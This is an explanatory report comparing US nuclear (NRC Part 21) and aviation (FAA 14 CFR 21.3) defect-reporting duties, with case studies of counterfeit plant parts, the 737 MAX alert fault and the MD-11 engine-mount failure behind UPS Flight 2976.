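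The auditors warned that unreported defects could reduce the margin of safety, because other plants and the manufacturer might not learn of a faulty design. They did not link any accident to an unreported defect. NRC managers said the audit would help clarify the rules and declined to comment formally.

Lochbaum (2011) commended the auditors in *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations*, a post on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry. But he noted that all plants have their own programmes for finding defective and worn-out parts. Defect reports add to this protection, so other plants may still find a fault that was not reported.

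### An abandoned rule change

The NRC Office of the Inspector General made five recommendations:

- revise Part 21 so that it fully conforms to section 206
- speed up interim guidance on what plants must report
- correct the event-reporting guidance from 2000
- review, revise and reissue the guidance from 1977
- add the existing inspection procedure for defect reporting to the baseline programme.

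The first recommendation was the most far-reaching because it would have changed the rule itself. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022), NRC staff told the commissioners in September 2011 that they planned to prepare the case for a rule change. A working group identified 25 possible improvements to Part 21, covering evaluation and reporting, the dedication of commercial items, and administrative matters. The staff held public meetings and published a document explaining the grounds for a new rule.

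The NRC never completed the rule revision. In 2014 the agency started Project Aim, an effort to become more efficient. In January 2016 the staff put the revision on a list of work to drop, and in April the commissioners agreed. They told the staff to monitor the effects of the cuts and report back if adjustments were necessary. In September the NRC informed its inspector general that work on the revision had ended, five years after it began.

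The inspector general's web page for the audit lists the five recommendations but gives no outcomes. Whether or not the other four were carried out, reporting kept falling. The 2022 inquiry found that the number of Part 21 reports from operating plants had dropped by at least another 50 percent since 2011. Some reactors closed during this period, but far fewer than half.

Fewer reports do not necessarily mean fewer defects. A source at one plant operator told investigators that two or three times a year the operator received parts that warranted a check under Part 21. The investigators found no Part 21 reports from that operator in the NRC's public document system.

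### Counterfeit parts

The 2022 inquiry began after people outside the NRC complained that most US nuclear plants contained counterfeit parts and that the agency had lowered its standards. The inspector general's definition of counterfeit covered deliberate imitations, parts sold under false pretences and parts that did not meet their specifications. Counterfeits are a useful test of defect reporting because the same seller may have supplied other plants.

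An NRC official described a case in which the shaft of an emergency service water pump, which supplies cooling water to safety equipment, snapped after a very short time in use. The operator investigated and confirmed that the shaft was counterfeit, but did not tell the NRC. The operator's regulatory compliance manager said that Part 21 applied only to counterfeits discovered before installation.

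The event rules did not require a report either, because they would have applied only if both emergency service water pumps had failed. Other plants therefore received no warning through the NRC, even though a defect reporting duty should cover this kind of single failure.

The official raised the case with the NRC's Part 21 specialists. They agreed with his concerns but told him to drop the matter. The agency's lawyers had interpreted the rules to mean that a plant could evaluate a failed part under the event rules and then report it under neither those rules nor Part 21. The specialists said they had already started work on a rule change to restore the original purpose of Part 21. The NRC later abandoned that change.

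At another plant, about 15 instruments monitored temperatures in the reactor building and could reveal a broken steam pipe. They began failing at a much higher rate than before, and there was evidence that some had been repaired with defective parts. The operator said it did not have to consider Part 21 because it had already checked the failures under the event rules. But those rules did not require a report, because no failure had shut down the reactor or caused a complete loss of a safety function. The NRC issued a green finding, its lowest level of significance, for poor maintenance.

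The investigators could not determine how many counterfeit parts were in use. They sampled one plant in each of the NRC's four regions and found that three of the four operators did not track counterfeits in their records of equipment problems. They also found nine records labelled as counterfeit or fraudulent items, and in three of these, operators had confirmed that such parts were used. Industry organisations had reported around ten potential cases since 2016. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear facilities, identified more than 100 incidents in the 2021 financial year, five of which involved safety-significant components.

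The comparison suggests that the industry's count may be too low, but it does not prove this, because the department's facilities differ from commercial power plants and are required to report counterfeits. There is also some evidence against an undercount, as the NRC's investigators had examined 12 counterfeit-related allegations since 2010 and substantiated none of them. The inspector general did not substantiate the claim that the NRC had lowered its standards, but thought the fall in reports and the abandoned rule change could give that impression.

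An NRC spokesperson told E&E News that nothing in the inquiry suggested an immediate safety concern and that the agency would review it thoroughly. NRC managers generally agreed with a companion audit, which made eight recommendations, including a new process for collecting information about counterfeits. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant operators, said the industry limited the risk by vetting suppliers, relying on original manufacturers and controlling purchases and maintenance. Operators also warn each other about faulty parts through industry organisations, but the audit did not assess how well this works.

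Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was less reassured. He said that confusing rules might be causing plants to miss serious problems, and that the commissioners had tried to reduce the industry's costs by stopping an attempt to fix this.

The 1991 provision on event reporting was still in force in June 2026. The NRC's proposed overhaul of reactor regulation is meant to clarify the defect reporting requirements. The new rule would solve the problem that the auditors identified in 2011 only if it specifies whether a plant must still evaluate a defective part under Part 21 after deciding that the part's failure was not a reportable event.

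## What must an aircraft manufacturer report, and by when?

Nuclear plants were confused about defects partly because one set of rules covers events and another covers defects. The FAA put both duties into a single section of its regulations, 14 CFR 21.3. Under either duty, an aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report from the time it determines that a fault is reportable. (The shared number is a coincidence, as the nuclear Part 21 belongs to a different title of the federal code.)

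### How the FAA wrote the rule

In March 1969 the FAA proposed that manufacturers notify it within four hours of a fault that created an "imminent hazard to flight". Most commenters broadly supported the proposal, but many objected to the details. The FAA responded to these objections when it published the rule on 19 February 1970.

| Objection | The FAA's answer |
|---|---|
| Four hours is too short to investigate a fault | It raised the limit to 24 hours |
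| The word "imminent" is unclear and hard to apply | It dropped the word, so any fault that could result in a hazard to flight was reportable |
| Manufacturers should first solve the problem or tell their customers | It refused, because it wanted to be able to order action as early as possible |
| Airlines that also hold design approvals would have to report the same fault twice | It excused them from the second report |
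| Foreign manufacturers normally report to their own national authorities | It exempted them |

The rule never took effect in this form. The FAA postponed it until 30 November, and in the meantime several people pointed out that any fault, even the failure of a single rivet, could result in a hazard to flight, so manufacturers would have to report every fault. Dropping the word "imminent" had probably made this problem worse.

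The FAA agreed that so many reports would defeat the rule's purpose. On 28 November, two days before the deadline, it published a replacement. It had consulted industry representatives as far as it could, but said there was no time for another round of public comment.

The new version replaced the general test of hazard with a list of occurrences and changed when the 24-hour reporting period began. Under the February version, the period began when a manufacturer "discovers or is informed of" a fault. The FAA now thought this would produce useless reports of unconfirmed problems, so the new version started the period only when the manufacturer had determined that the fault was reportable.

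The FAA gave manufacturers more time twice. It first extended the reporting limit from four hours to 24 so that they could make a preliminary investigation. In November it let them finish investigating before the period began, but kept the 24-hour limit.

Later amendments have changed little. The FAA's *Reporting of failures, malfunctions, and defects*, from the 2011 edition of the code, prints the old text alongside a 2009 revision that took effect in April 2011. The revision changed "quality control system" to "quality system" and made a duty to help correct unsafe equipment cover all aircraft products. The FAA's 2024 edition dates the latest amendment to March 2018, and that amendment appears only to have removed the names of particular FAA offices. The 1970 list is unchanged apart from a misprint. In August 2026 the contents list in the FAA's *14 CFR Part 21* still included 21.3 under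 the same heading, though the wording of the section may have changed recently.

### Who has to report

Section 21.3 applies to companies that hold a type certificate, including a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design. It also applies to companies that make a product under licence from the certificate holder.

Companies that hold either of two other approvals have the same duty. A parts manufacturer approval allows a company to make replacement or modification parts, and a technical standard order authorisation covers equipment, such as seats, built to an FAA standard. In each case, the company reports on the products and parts it manufactures.

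A supplier that holds none of these approvals has no duty under 21.3. If a foundry discovers that it has sold cracked castings to an engine manufacturer, only the engine manufacturer has to report them to the FAA, and only once it learns of the cracks. The nuclear rule extends further down the supply chain and, unlike 21.3, binds directors and officers personally.

### The thirteen occurrences

Paragraph (a) of 21.3 is an event reporting duty. It covers any failure, malfunction or defect that the manufacturer determines has resulted in a listed occurrence. Paragraph (b) is a defect reporting duty and covers defects that could result in one, once the product has left the quality system. Both use the same list:

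1. a fire caused by a fault in a system or equipment
2. an exhaust system fault that damages the engine or nearby parts of the aircraft
3. toxic or noxious gases in the cockpit or cabin
4. a fault in a propeller control system
5. structural failure of a propeller, or of a helicopter's rotor hub or blade
6. a leak of flammable fluid where an ignition source normally exists
7. a brake failure caused by structural or material failure during operation
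8. a significant defect or failure in the aircraft's primary structure, caused by fatigue, corrosion or the like
9. abnormal vibration or buffeting caused by a structural or system fault
10. an engine failure
11. a structural or flight control fault that interferes with normal control or makes the aircraft fly worse
12. the complete loss of more than one electrical generating system or hydraulic system during a flight or other operation
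13. the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument during a flight or other operation.

A manufacturer must report a fire in a galley oven with faulty wiring, even if the crew put it out within seconds. It must also report a worn control cable that makes the aircraft hard to turn, even if the pilot lands safely. It does not have to report a fire in a passenger's telephone, because no aircraft system failed.

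A manufacturer's duty to report a fault depends on whether it is a listed occurrence, not on whether it is "serious". Some of the listed items have conditions that are easy to miss. In a training sheet for aviation workers, ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, notes that a leak of flammable fluid counts only near an ignition source. ARSA also says that a brake failure caused by a complete hydraulic loss is reportable, but under item 12 rather than the item on brakes. This seems to need a qualification, because item 12 requires the loss of more than one system.

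When an engine fails in service, its manufacturer must report the failure even if the crew handled it well, because engine failure is on the list of reportable events. The manufacturer does not have to judge how serious the hazard was, whereas the maker of a leaking pump seal would have to under the nuclear rule.

A list can leave things out. Airlines must report an evacuation slide that fails to inflate, even in a training exercise, but nothing on the manufacturers' list covers emergency exits or slides. A defective slide could trap passengers in a burning aircraft without causing the fire or any of the other twelve listed occurrences. A general test of whether a defect is hazardous would cover it.

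The list also leaves room for judgement about which latent defects to report. Paragraph (b) covers defects that "could" result in a listed occurrence and sets no minimum probability. A badly made rivet might cause a significant structural failure if enough others gave way too, so the 1970 objection still has some force. In practice, the manufacturer decides, because the duty applies only to defects that "it determines" could have such a result.

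The FAA requires more for new designs approved under Early ETOPS, a method that allows an aircraft to fly long routes far from an airport before it has built up a service record. The manufacturer must have a system for reporting, tracking and resolving problems. The system must cover any event that would endanger the flight, as well as lesser problems such as a precautionary reduction in thrust. The manufacturer must run it until the world fleet has flown 250,000 engine-hours and, for twin-engine aircraft, until the rate of engine shutdowns is also low and stable.

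### The 24 hours

If a manufacturer determines at 3 p.m. on Thursday that a fault is reportable, its report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday. If it decides this on Friday afternoon, the report is due on Saturday, but 21.3 allows the manufacturer to submit it on Monday. If a report is due on a public holiday, the manufacturer can submit it on the next working day.

Section 21.3 does not limit how long a manufacturer may take to decide whether a defect is reportable, and it requires no interim report like the one in the nuclear rule. A manufacturer could test a suspect part for six months without having to tell the FAA under 21.3, as long as it had not yet determined that the part was reportable. So although the FAA's 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the nuclear limits, a slow investigation could make the FAA wait longer than the NRC.

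The report can be brief. It must identify the product, the system involved and the nature of the fault, as far as this information is available. The rule does not require the company to give the cause, the number of affected aircraft or a repair plan, so once the company has made its determination, it cannot delay reporting because its investigation is incomplete. In its non-binding 2010 advisory circular, the FAA suggests that manufacturers contact its nearest certification office within the 24 hours and agree on how to send further information. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* lists progress updates and a follow-up report as the last step.

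### Exceptions and the cracked nut

A manufacturer does not have to report an occurrence under paragraph (a) if it determines that:

- improper maintenance or use caused the fault
- somebody else has already reported it to the FAA
- someone has reported it to the National Transportation Safety Board under the accident rules.

Products from foreign manufacturers are also exempt if the FAA has approved them under its import rules. The FAA relies on the manufacturer's national authority to report any danger, under agreements between the United States and that authority's country.

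The FAA's circular illustrates the maintenance exception with a "B" nut, a coupling nut that joins two lengths of pipe. The nut has a hidden defect and cracks when a mechanic tightens it to the torque given in the instructions. The manufacturer should report this failure because the mechanic did nothing wrong. But the manufacturer does not have to report a part that wore out and failed because of poor maintenance, even if the crew had to shut down an engine.

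If the nut is on a fuel pipe, small changes in the facts affect the answer.

| What happens | Must the manufacturer report it? |
|---|---|
| The nut cracks at the correct torque and fuel leaks beside a hot exhaust | Yes, because a defect has caused a listed occurrence |
| A mechanic overtightens a sound nut and causes the same leak | No, because improper maintenance caused it |
| A mechanic notices the crack before any fuel leaks | Yes, if the manufacturer determines that the defect could cause such a leak |
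| An inspector finds the crack at the factory, which has not delivered any nuts with this flaw | No, because the defect has not left the quality system |

The FAA explained in November 1970 that a manufacturer must report a defect if any of the defective products have left its system. In the last case, the company would have to report the crack even if it found it in a nut that was still at the factory, as long as half the batch had already gone to customers.

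The exceptions apply only to paragraph (a). Read literally, 21.3 still requires a manufacturer to report a latent defect in a delivered product even if an airline has already reported a failure the defect caused. This makes sense because the airline knows about one broken nut, while the manufacturer may know that thousands of others have the same flaw.

### From a report to an airworthiness directive

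The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) sets out how the agency's engineers handle safety information, including reports from manufacturers. They first identify the hazard and make a preliminary risk assessment. If the danger is urgent, they can start corrective action at once. They then analyze the risk more fully, and a corrective action review board considers the case. The engineers investigate the cause if necessary and choose a remedy for the fleet.

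Under voluntary agreements with the FAA, manufacturers can do much of the risk analysis themselves, using their own methods, while the agency's engineers oversee it. The FAA then relies on these manufacturers to report faults and to help estimate how dangerous they are.

The strongest remedy is an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order. According to the FAA's *Part 39* (2023), the agency issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The eCFR's *What actions do airworthiness directives require?* lists inspections, limits on use and any other action needed to correct the unsafe condition. For the cracked nut, a directive might order operators to inspect every nut from the batch before the next flight and replace the bad ones. The FAA can also issue a special airworthiness information bulletin,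 which gives advice.

Reporting a defect does not oblige the manufacturer to recall the product. According to a second ARSA training sheet, if an accident investigation or a report from an operator or repair station shows that a manufacturing or design defect has made a product unsafe, the manufacturer must send the FAA the results of its own investigation and its plans for correction if the FAA asks for them. If existing products need repair, the manufacturer must also supply the data for a directive.

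### Reports from airlines and repair stations

Airlines, some other commercial operators and repair stations must also report to the FAA. Their service difficulty reports describe faults they find in aircraft and parts. Owners of private aircraft may send reports voluntarily. The FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024) traces such reporting to the 1930s, long before manufacturers had a similar duty.

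The early rule required operators to report any fault that had endangered an aircraft or could have done so. Operators complained that this was too vague, much as manufacturers would in 1970. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, responded by adding a list of reportable events but kept the general requirement. Airlines today must report the listed events and any other fault that, in their opinion, has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. The FAA gave manufacturers only a list, so an airline may have to report a new kind of fault when the manufacturer does not.

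Repair stations must report a serious fault within 96 hours of discovering it. Airlines group their reports into 24-hour periods starting at 9 a.m. and must submit each group within 96 hours of the period's end. They may not withhold a report because some information is missing.

If a defective nut leaks fuel during a flight on the afternoon of Monday 9 March 2026, the airline's reporting day ends at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The 96-hour deadline then falls on Saturday, so the airline has until Monday 16 March to report the leak. It might then send the nut to the manufacturer, whose laboratory finds on Monday 30 March that a whole batch has the same flaw. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the leak again, but it must report the defect in the batch by the next day. In this example, the FAA learns of the leak two weeks before it learns of the defect.

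Service difficulty reports go into a central database that manufacturers, operators and FAA staff can consult, while manufacturers send theirs directly to a certification office. An airline's report may prompt a manufacturer to investigate, and the two companies often work together to find the cause.

In 2011 the FAA cancelled its internal instructions for handling service difficulty reports, and it did not replace them until March 2024. It conceded that its management of the information had by then become "very inconsistent". The new instructions direct inspectors to check that the reports are accurate and complete. If a report suggests that other aircraft of the same design may be unsafe, the FAA encourages but does not require inspectors to consult its specialists or certification engineers.

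## How well has the aviation duty worked?

Boeing twice learned of a fault in an airliner, judged that it did not endanger flight and let the aircraft keep flying. One fault was a missing cockpit alert on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The other was a weak bearing in the engine mounts of the MD-11. In November 2025 an engine came off a UPS MD-11 freighter, and 15 people died. Boeing badly misjudged the danger from the bearing. It is much less clear whether Boeing broke 21.3 in either case, because the rule lets the manufacturer decide whether a fault must be reported.

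### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure this angle. If the two readings differ for long enough, pilots should see the message "AOA Disagree" on their displays, which means that one of the sensors is probably faulty.

Boeing meant every 737 MAX to have this alert. But in the software its supplier delivered, the alert worked only if the airline had also bought an optional gauge showing the angle of attack. Most airlines had not, so about four in five of the aircraft had no working alert. In a public statement on 5 May 2019, Boeing said its engineers had discovered the fault in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. Company specialists reviewed it and concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the correction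 could wait for the next planned software update. The House Transportation Committee later found that Boeing had decided in November 2017 to postpone the correction until 2020. In the meantime, Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. One sensor had been giving false readings, which caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told the FAA about the missing alert in November, more than a year after discovering that it was missing. A Boeing safety review board considered the question again in December and reached the same conclusion.

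The FAA largely agreed with Boeing. Its review board rated the problem as low risk, although the agency said Boeing could have reduced confusion by telling airlines sooner. Indonesia's accident investigators, however, listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash. The same sensor had given wrong readings on the aircraft's previous flight. Because no alert appeared, that crew could not log one, and the mechanics who worked on the aircraft overnight lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the sensor.

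The House committee's final report, published in September 2020, accused Boeing of concealing the fault from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The FAA had told the committee that its safety regulations did not require such an alert. But once Boeing included the alert in the approved design, the alert had to work on every 737 MAX the company built. Boeing may therefore have broken the rules on building aircraft to their approved design, which are separate from 21.3.

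Section 21.3 probably did not require Boeing to report the missing alert. The thirteen occurrences it lists include the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, but the alert concerned angle-of-attack sensors. They also include flight control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. MCAS did interfere with control, but the missing alert only made a bad sensor harder to notice. A lawyer could reply that the missing alert "could" lead to a loss of control by leaving a bad sensor in place for the next flight, as seems to have happened in Indonesia. But Boeing had to report only defects that it determined could have this result, and it had determined that this one was harmless.

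Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, the missing alert would have counted as a deviation, so Boeing would have had to evaluate it within 60 days or send the regulator an interim report. But if the evaluation had found no substantial hazard, Boeing would not have had to file a defect report under that rule either. After the crashes, Congress passed a 2020 law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems while the FAA is still considering a design.

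### The engine mount on the MD-11

Each wing engine of an MD-11 hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs, one behind the other, hold a single steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches the lugs to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a collar called a race.

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when both lugs on the left engine's mount broke. The engine and its pylon tore away, and the aircraft rose about 30 feet before crashing into an industrial area. Three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the bearing race had also split in two. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had started all around a groove on the inside of the race and spread through about 75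 percent of the fracture surface.

McDonnell Douglas designed the MD-11, and Boeing became responsible for it when the companies merged in 1997. By early 2009, operators had found several broken or damaged bearings. The details below come from Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) and AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*. A flight cycle is one takeoff and landing.

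| Date | Flight cycles | What the operator found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | A race broken in half and a bent lug | Boeing advised replacing the bearing at once and the whole mount at the next heavy maintenance visit |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | A broken race | FedEx told the FAA; Boeing approved the repair, apparently without knowing that the bearing had broken |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | A broken race and a cracked lug | Boeing's safety review board decided that it was not a safety issue, and Boeing told the FAA so |
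| May 2008 to February 2009 | Up to 13,650 | Three more bearing problems, one with bent lugs | Boeing added one of them to its 2007 case |

Boeing reasoned in 2007 that a broken bearing would not make the joint fail, because if one lug gave way, the other would carry the load and mechanics would see the damage at a regular inspection. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, said at an NTSB hearing in May 2026 that people had expected the failure of one lug to be "very visible and very obvious", according to AJC's *Years before UPS plane crash, similar flaws were recorded* (2026).

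But the two lugs shared a weakness, like the two reactor valves with stems made from the same bad alloy. Both held the same bearing, and when its race split, the load on them changed. Operators had already reported this problem to Boeing, describing bent lugs as well as broken races.

### The 2011 service letter

Boeing responded to the failures by redesigning the bearing without the groove and, in May 2008, sending operators a service letter that recommended the new version. When Boeing updated the letter on 7 February 2011, it described four broken races on three aircraft. Boeing told operators that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". Mechanics were to check during their normal inspections, usually every 60 months, that no part of the race was sticking out from the lugs. Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with the new type but did not forbid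 operators to fit the old type again.

Neither version of the letter mentioned damage to the lugs. The type of document also affected how operators read it, because manufacturers use service bulletins for notable safety problems and service letters mostly for routine updates. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, told The Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had issued a service bulletin in 1980 that called a failure of the bearing race a "safety of flight condition". He was surprised that Boeing had not done the same in 2011.

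UPS revised its maintenance manual after the 2008 letter and decided in 2011 that it needed to do nothing more. According to UPS's slides for the hearing, it heard nothing further from Boeing about bearing failures (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some mechanics who worked on UPS aircraft told investigators they had never heard of the 2011 letter. David Springer, a UPS engineering director, testified that Boeing had made the problem "sound almost benign" and that UPS would have asked different questions if it had known about the lugs.

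UPS has an interest in blaming Boeing, and it could have done more itself. Boeing had recommended closer inspections years before the crash, but UPS never made them compulsory, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026), which draws on documents the NTSB released in July. Guzzetti thought Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all contributed to the accident.

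### Who heard about the failures

After the crash, NTSB investigators searched for earlier failures of the same kind and found ten. Operators or repair companies had told Boeing about seven of them, and the FAA had received reports of four. Only two were reported to both, so Boeing knew of five failures that the FAA did not. Nobody had told either of them about the most recent failure, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022.

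NTSB member Tom Chapman said the FAA should have received reports of all ten. In AJC's account, he did not specify which rule required this or who should have reported. Airlines and repair stations have their own reporting duties, and Boeing could not have reported the 2022 failure because it did not know about it.

FAA officials testified that four reports spread over many years would not have been enough to reveal a trend. The reports may also have been hard to connect. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, witnesses said that operators use inconsistent part names and codes in service difficulty reports, so a search for one part can miss some of its failures.

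The missing reports mattered again in 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ), when Boeing asked the FAA to relax the inspection schedule. Operators originally had to inspect the lugs thoroughly, using methods that can detect hidden cracks, once an aircraft reached 19,900 cycles. Boeing wanted to raise this to 29,260 so that airlines could do more of their major maintenance at one time. It supported the request with fatigue calculations from the aircraft's original certification. By then Boeing had received seven reports of bearings failing well before 19,900 cycles, but it does not seem to have considered them, according to WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026). The FAA approved the change after a month without asking for more information.

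The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles. Under the old schedule, mechanics would have had to inspect its lugs thoroughly about 1,100 cycles before the crash, though they might not have found a crack.

Justin Konopaske, a Boeing engineering director, conceded at the hearing that the company should have told the FAA about the failures when it asked for the change. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy also criticised the FAA, because it already knew about the service letter and two of the failures and could have asked about the rest.

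More reports alone might not have prevented the accident. Boeing told the FAA about the September 2007 failure, and the agency accepted its explanation. Both organisations have since acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk. The FAA seems mainly to have lacked the evidence that contradicted Boeing's explanation. Violette testified that the crack found in the lug in September 2007 never entered the process through which Boeing reported safety problems to the agency. If it had, she said, the decision "might very well have been different". One report of a cracked lug could have been more useful than several reports of broken bearings, because Boeing had an explanation for why broken bearings did not matter.

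### Did 21.3 require more reports?

The NTSB has not said how well the aviation duty has worked. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, Homendy (2026) told the parties that the hearing was for finding facts and that the board would not allow questions about fault or legal liability. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the investigation was still open a year after the crash, so the board had not yet announced a probable cause.

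The relevant item on the list of occurrences is the eighth, on significant defects in an aircraft's primary structure. Whether a broken bearing meets this description is open to argument. The company that made the pylons had classified the lugs as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could be catastrophic, but it had not put the bearings in the same class. (In AVweb, a former Boeing safety engineer writes that the lugs were in a lower class too. This is hard to reconcile with Boeing's request to relax inspections, which covered 104 principal structural elements, including the lugs.)

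A cracked or bent lug fits the description much better. In 2002 and September 2007, the damage was bad enough for Boeing to recommend replacing the whole mount. But whether 21.3 required Boeing to report each failure also depends on what Boeing knew and decided at the time.

| Failure | Did 21.3 require Boeing to report it? |
|---|---|
| July 2002, bent lug | Probably, if Boeing determined that the damage was significant, but it no longer has its analysis |
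| August 2007, broken race | No, because FedEx had already reported it and Boeing apparently did not know that the bearing had broken |
| September 2007, cracked lug | Boeing did report the event, but the crack seems to have been missing from what it sent |
| 2008 and 2009, one case with bent lugs | Arguably for the bent lugs, on the same reasoning as in 2002 |
| December 2022, FedEx aircraft | No, because nobody had told Boeing |

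The September 2007 report may be the clearest candidate for a breach. A report must describe the fault as far as the available information allows, and someone at Boeing had examined the crack and decided it was too large to grind out. But a breach would also depend on whether 21.3 required this report. Boeing might say it sent the report under a separate 2005 agreement with the FAA about how it would review and report safety problems.

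Boeing also had to consider whether the bearing's design was a latent defect that could cause a structural failure in other MD-11s. It wrongly concluded that it was not, and on a literal reading of the rule, that conclusion ended its duty. The FAA acknowledges in its 2024 instructions on service difficulty reports that the rule's phrase "when it determines" calls for the company to make a safety decision. A manufacturer that makes this decision carelessly may be negligent without breaking the reporting rule. It would break the rule if it knew a defect was dangerous and pretended otherwise, but no public evidence about the MD-11 shows that Boeing did this.

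Scott Hirsch, a senior Boeing director, testified that the company lacked the records to explain why it had reported some of the failures and not others. He added that Boeing would have to report all of them today under its agreement with the FAA. That admission concerns current practice and does not settle what the law required in 2002 or 2007. Even the nuclear rule on keeping records might not have helped, because it requires companies to keep evaluations for only five years, and Boeing could have discarded the 2002 analysis long before the crash.

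### How much goes unreported?

Four reports out of ten is a poor record, but it covers one part on one type of aircraft, and investigators looked only because an engine had fallen off, so it can't be used to estimate a general rate. Neither the Transportation Department's Inspector General nor the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, appears to have produced an aviation counterpart to the 2011 audit of defect reporting by nuclear plants.

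Some of the failures were missing from the records because nobody had found them, so no reporting duty would have revealed them. When UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s after the crash, it found broken races on three. Investigators also learned of a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, with the same problem. Mechanics had found these four cases in a few weeks of inspections, compared with ten known over the previous 23 years.

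Brian Knaup, an FAA manager, testified that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 reports a year under their agreement, and that about half of them concern potential safety issues. Between 50 and 100 lead to airworthiness directives, so if those figures are typical, at most one report in 40 results in a binding order. The problem with the MD-11 was therefore less a general lack of reports from Boeing than a mistaken judgement in 2007, which kept later failures out of the reports or made them look routine. In 2007, Boeing could treat a new failure as an extension of an old case. Today it would have to open a new case each time, and several similar cases could prompt the FAA to investigate.

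The remedy was fairly simple. In May 2026 the FAA allowed MD-11s to fly again if operators inspected the mounts more often and replaced the bearings every 4,000 cycles. The earliest failure in the table came at 6,058 cycles, so under this limit operators would have replaced all of those bearings before they broke.

### Penalties for not reporting

The FAA does not mention penalties in its advisory circular on 21.3, and examples of fines for breaking this rule are hard to find. Public accounts of the 737 MAX alert and the MD-11 bearing describe none. The FAA has penalised manufacturers for other failings, such as poor quality control, but those cases do not show that it enforces the reporting duty.

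One possible explanation is that manufacturers nearly always comply. The wording of 21.3 suggests another, that the FAA would have trouble proving a violation. It would need evidence that the company had determined a fault to be reportable and then failed to report it within 24 hours. If the company's records show that its engineers thought the fault harmless, or if there are no records, the FAA has little evidence of such a determination. The NRC can more easily prove that a nuclear supplier missed the 60-day limit for evaluating a deviation, because that period starts from a dated document.

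### Enforcement through private lawsuits

A manufacturer that hides a defect may have more to fear from accident victims than from the FAA. This is especially true of companies that make small aircraft, because of the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. These companies had complained of lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Under the Act, people generally cannot sue a manufacturer over an accident that happens more than 18 years after it delivered the aircraft to its first buyer. The limit applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not carrying passengers on scheduled flights. A separate 18-year period for each new part starts when it is installed.

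The manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly misled the FAA, or concealed or withheld "required information" about the aircraft's performance, maintenance or operation. Section 21.3 is one of the rules that determine what information is required once an aircraft is in service. Suppose a propeller manufacturer learned in 1995 that its blades were cracking, concluded that the cracks could make a blade fail, and did not report them. If a blade made in 1990 broke in 2026 and killed the pilot, the pilot's family could still sue, even though the 18 years had ended long before.

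The family would have a hard case to make, however. They must set out specific facts in the complaint, before seeing most of the company's documents, and then prove them. They must also show that the missing information was connected to the accident. And if the manufacturer had honestly decided that the cracks were harmless, it could argue that 21.3 did not require it to report them to the FAA, so it had withheld nothing.

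In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*, federal courts considered whether victims can claim damages for the failure to report itself. The case arose from the 2005 crash of a Cessna 172 in North Carolina, which killed the pilot, David Sikkelee. His widow argued that a badly designed carburettor had made the engine lose power, and sued several companies, including Lycoming, which held the engine's type certificate. She also claimed that Lycoming had known of the problem and had failed to notify the FAA as 21.3 required.

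In 2014 the trial judge dismissed her claims about the engine's design, ruling that federal aviation law displaced them, but let her continue with the claim that Lycoming had violated 21.3 by failing to notify the FAA. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, restored the design claims in 2016. The judge later dismissed them again for other reasons and also dismissed the reporting claim. In 2018 the appeals court again restored the design claims but upheld the dismissal of the reporting claim.

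Mrs Sikkelee could therefore seek damages for a dangerous design but not for Lycoming's failure to report to the regulator. Under the 1994 Act, a failure to report can still help a plaintiff by removing the time limit on a claim about the design. Either way, a court will consider the matter only after somebody has been hurt, so lawsuits do little to make a manufacturer report a defect that has not yet caused an accident. The families of people killed in Louisville can claim that Boeing was negligent without showing that it broke 21.3. A lawsuit against Boeing and others was due back in court at the end of November 2026.

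## Do these duties apply before a product is released?

These duties mostly do not apply before release. Under both rules, the duty to report a hidden fault generally begins when the product leaves the manufacturer, so a manufacturer that catches a dangerous fault earlier can usually correct it without telling anyone. Some narrower rules apply sooner, to companies that are still building a nuclear plant or seeking approval for a design, and these rules are closer to what a law on unreleased AI models would need.

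### Delivery and the quality system

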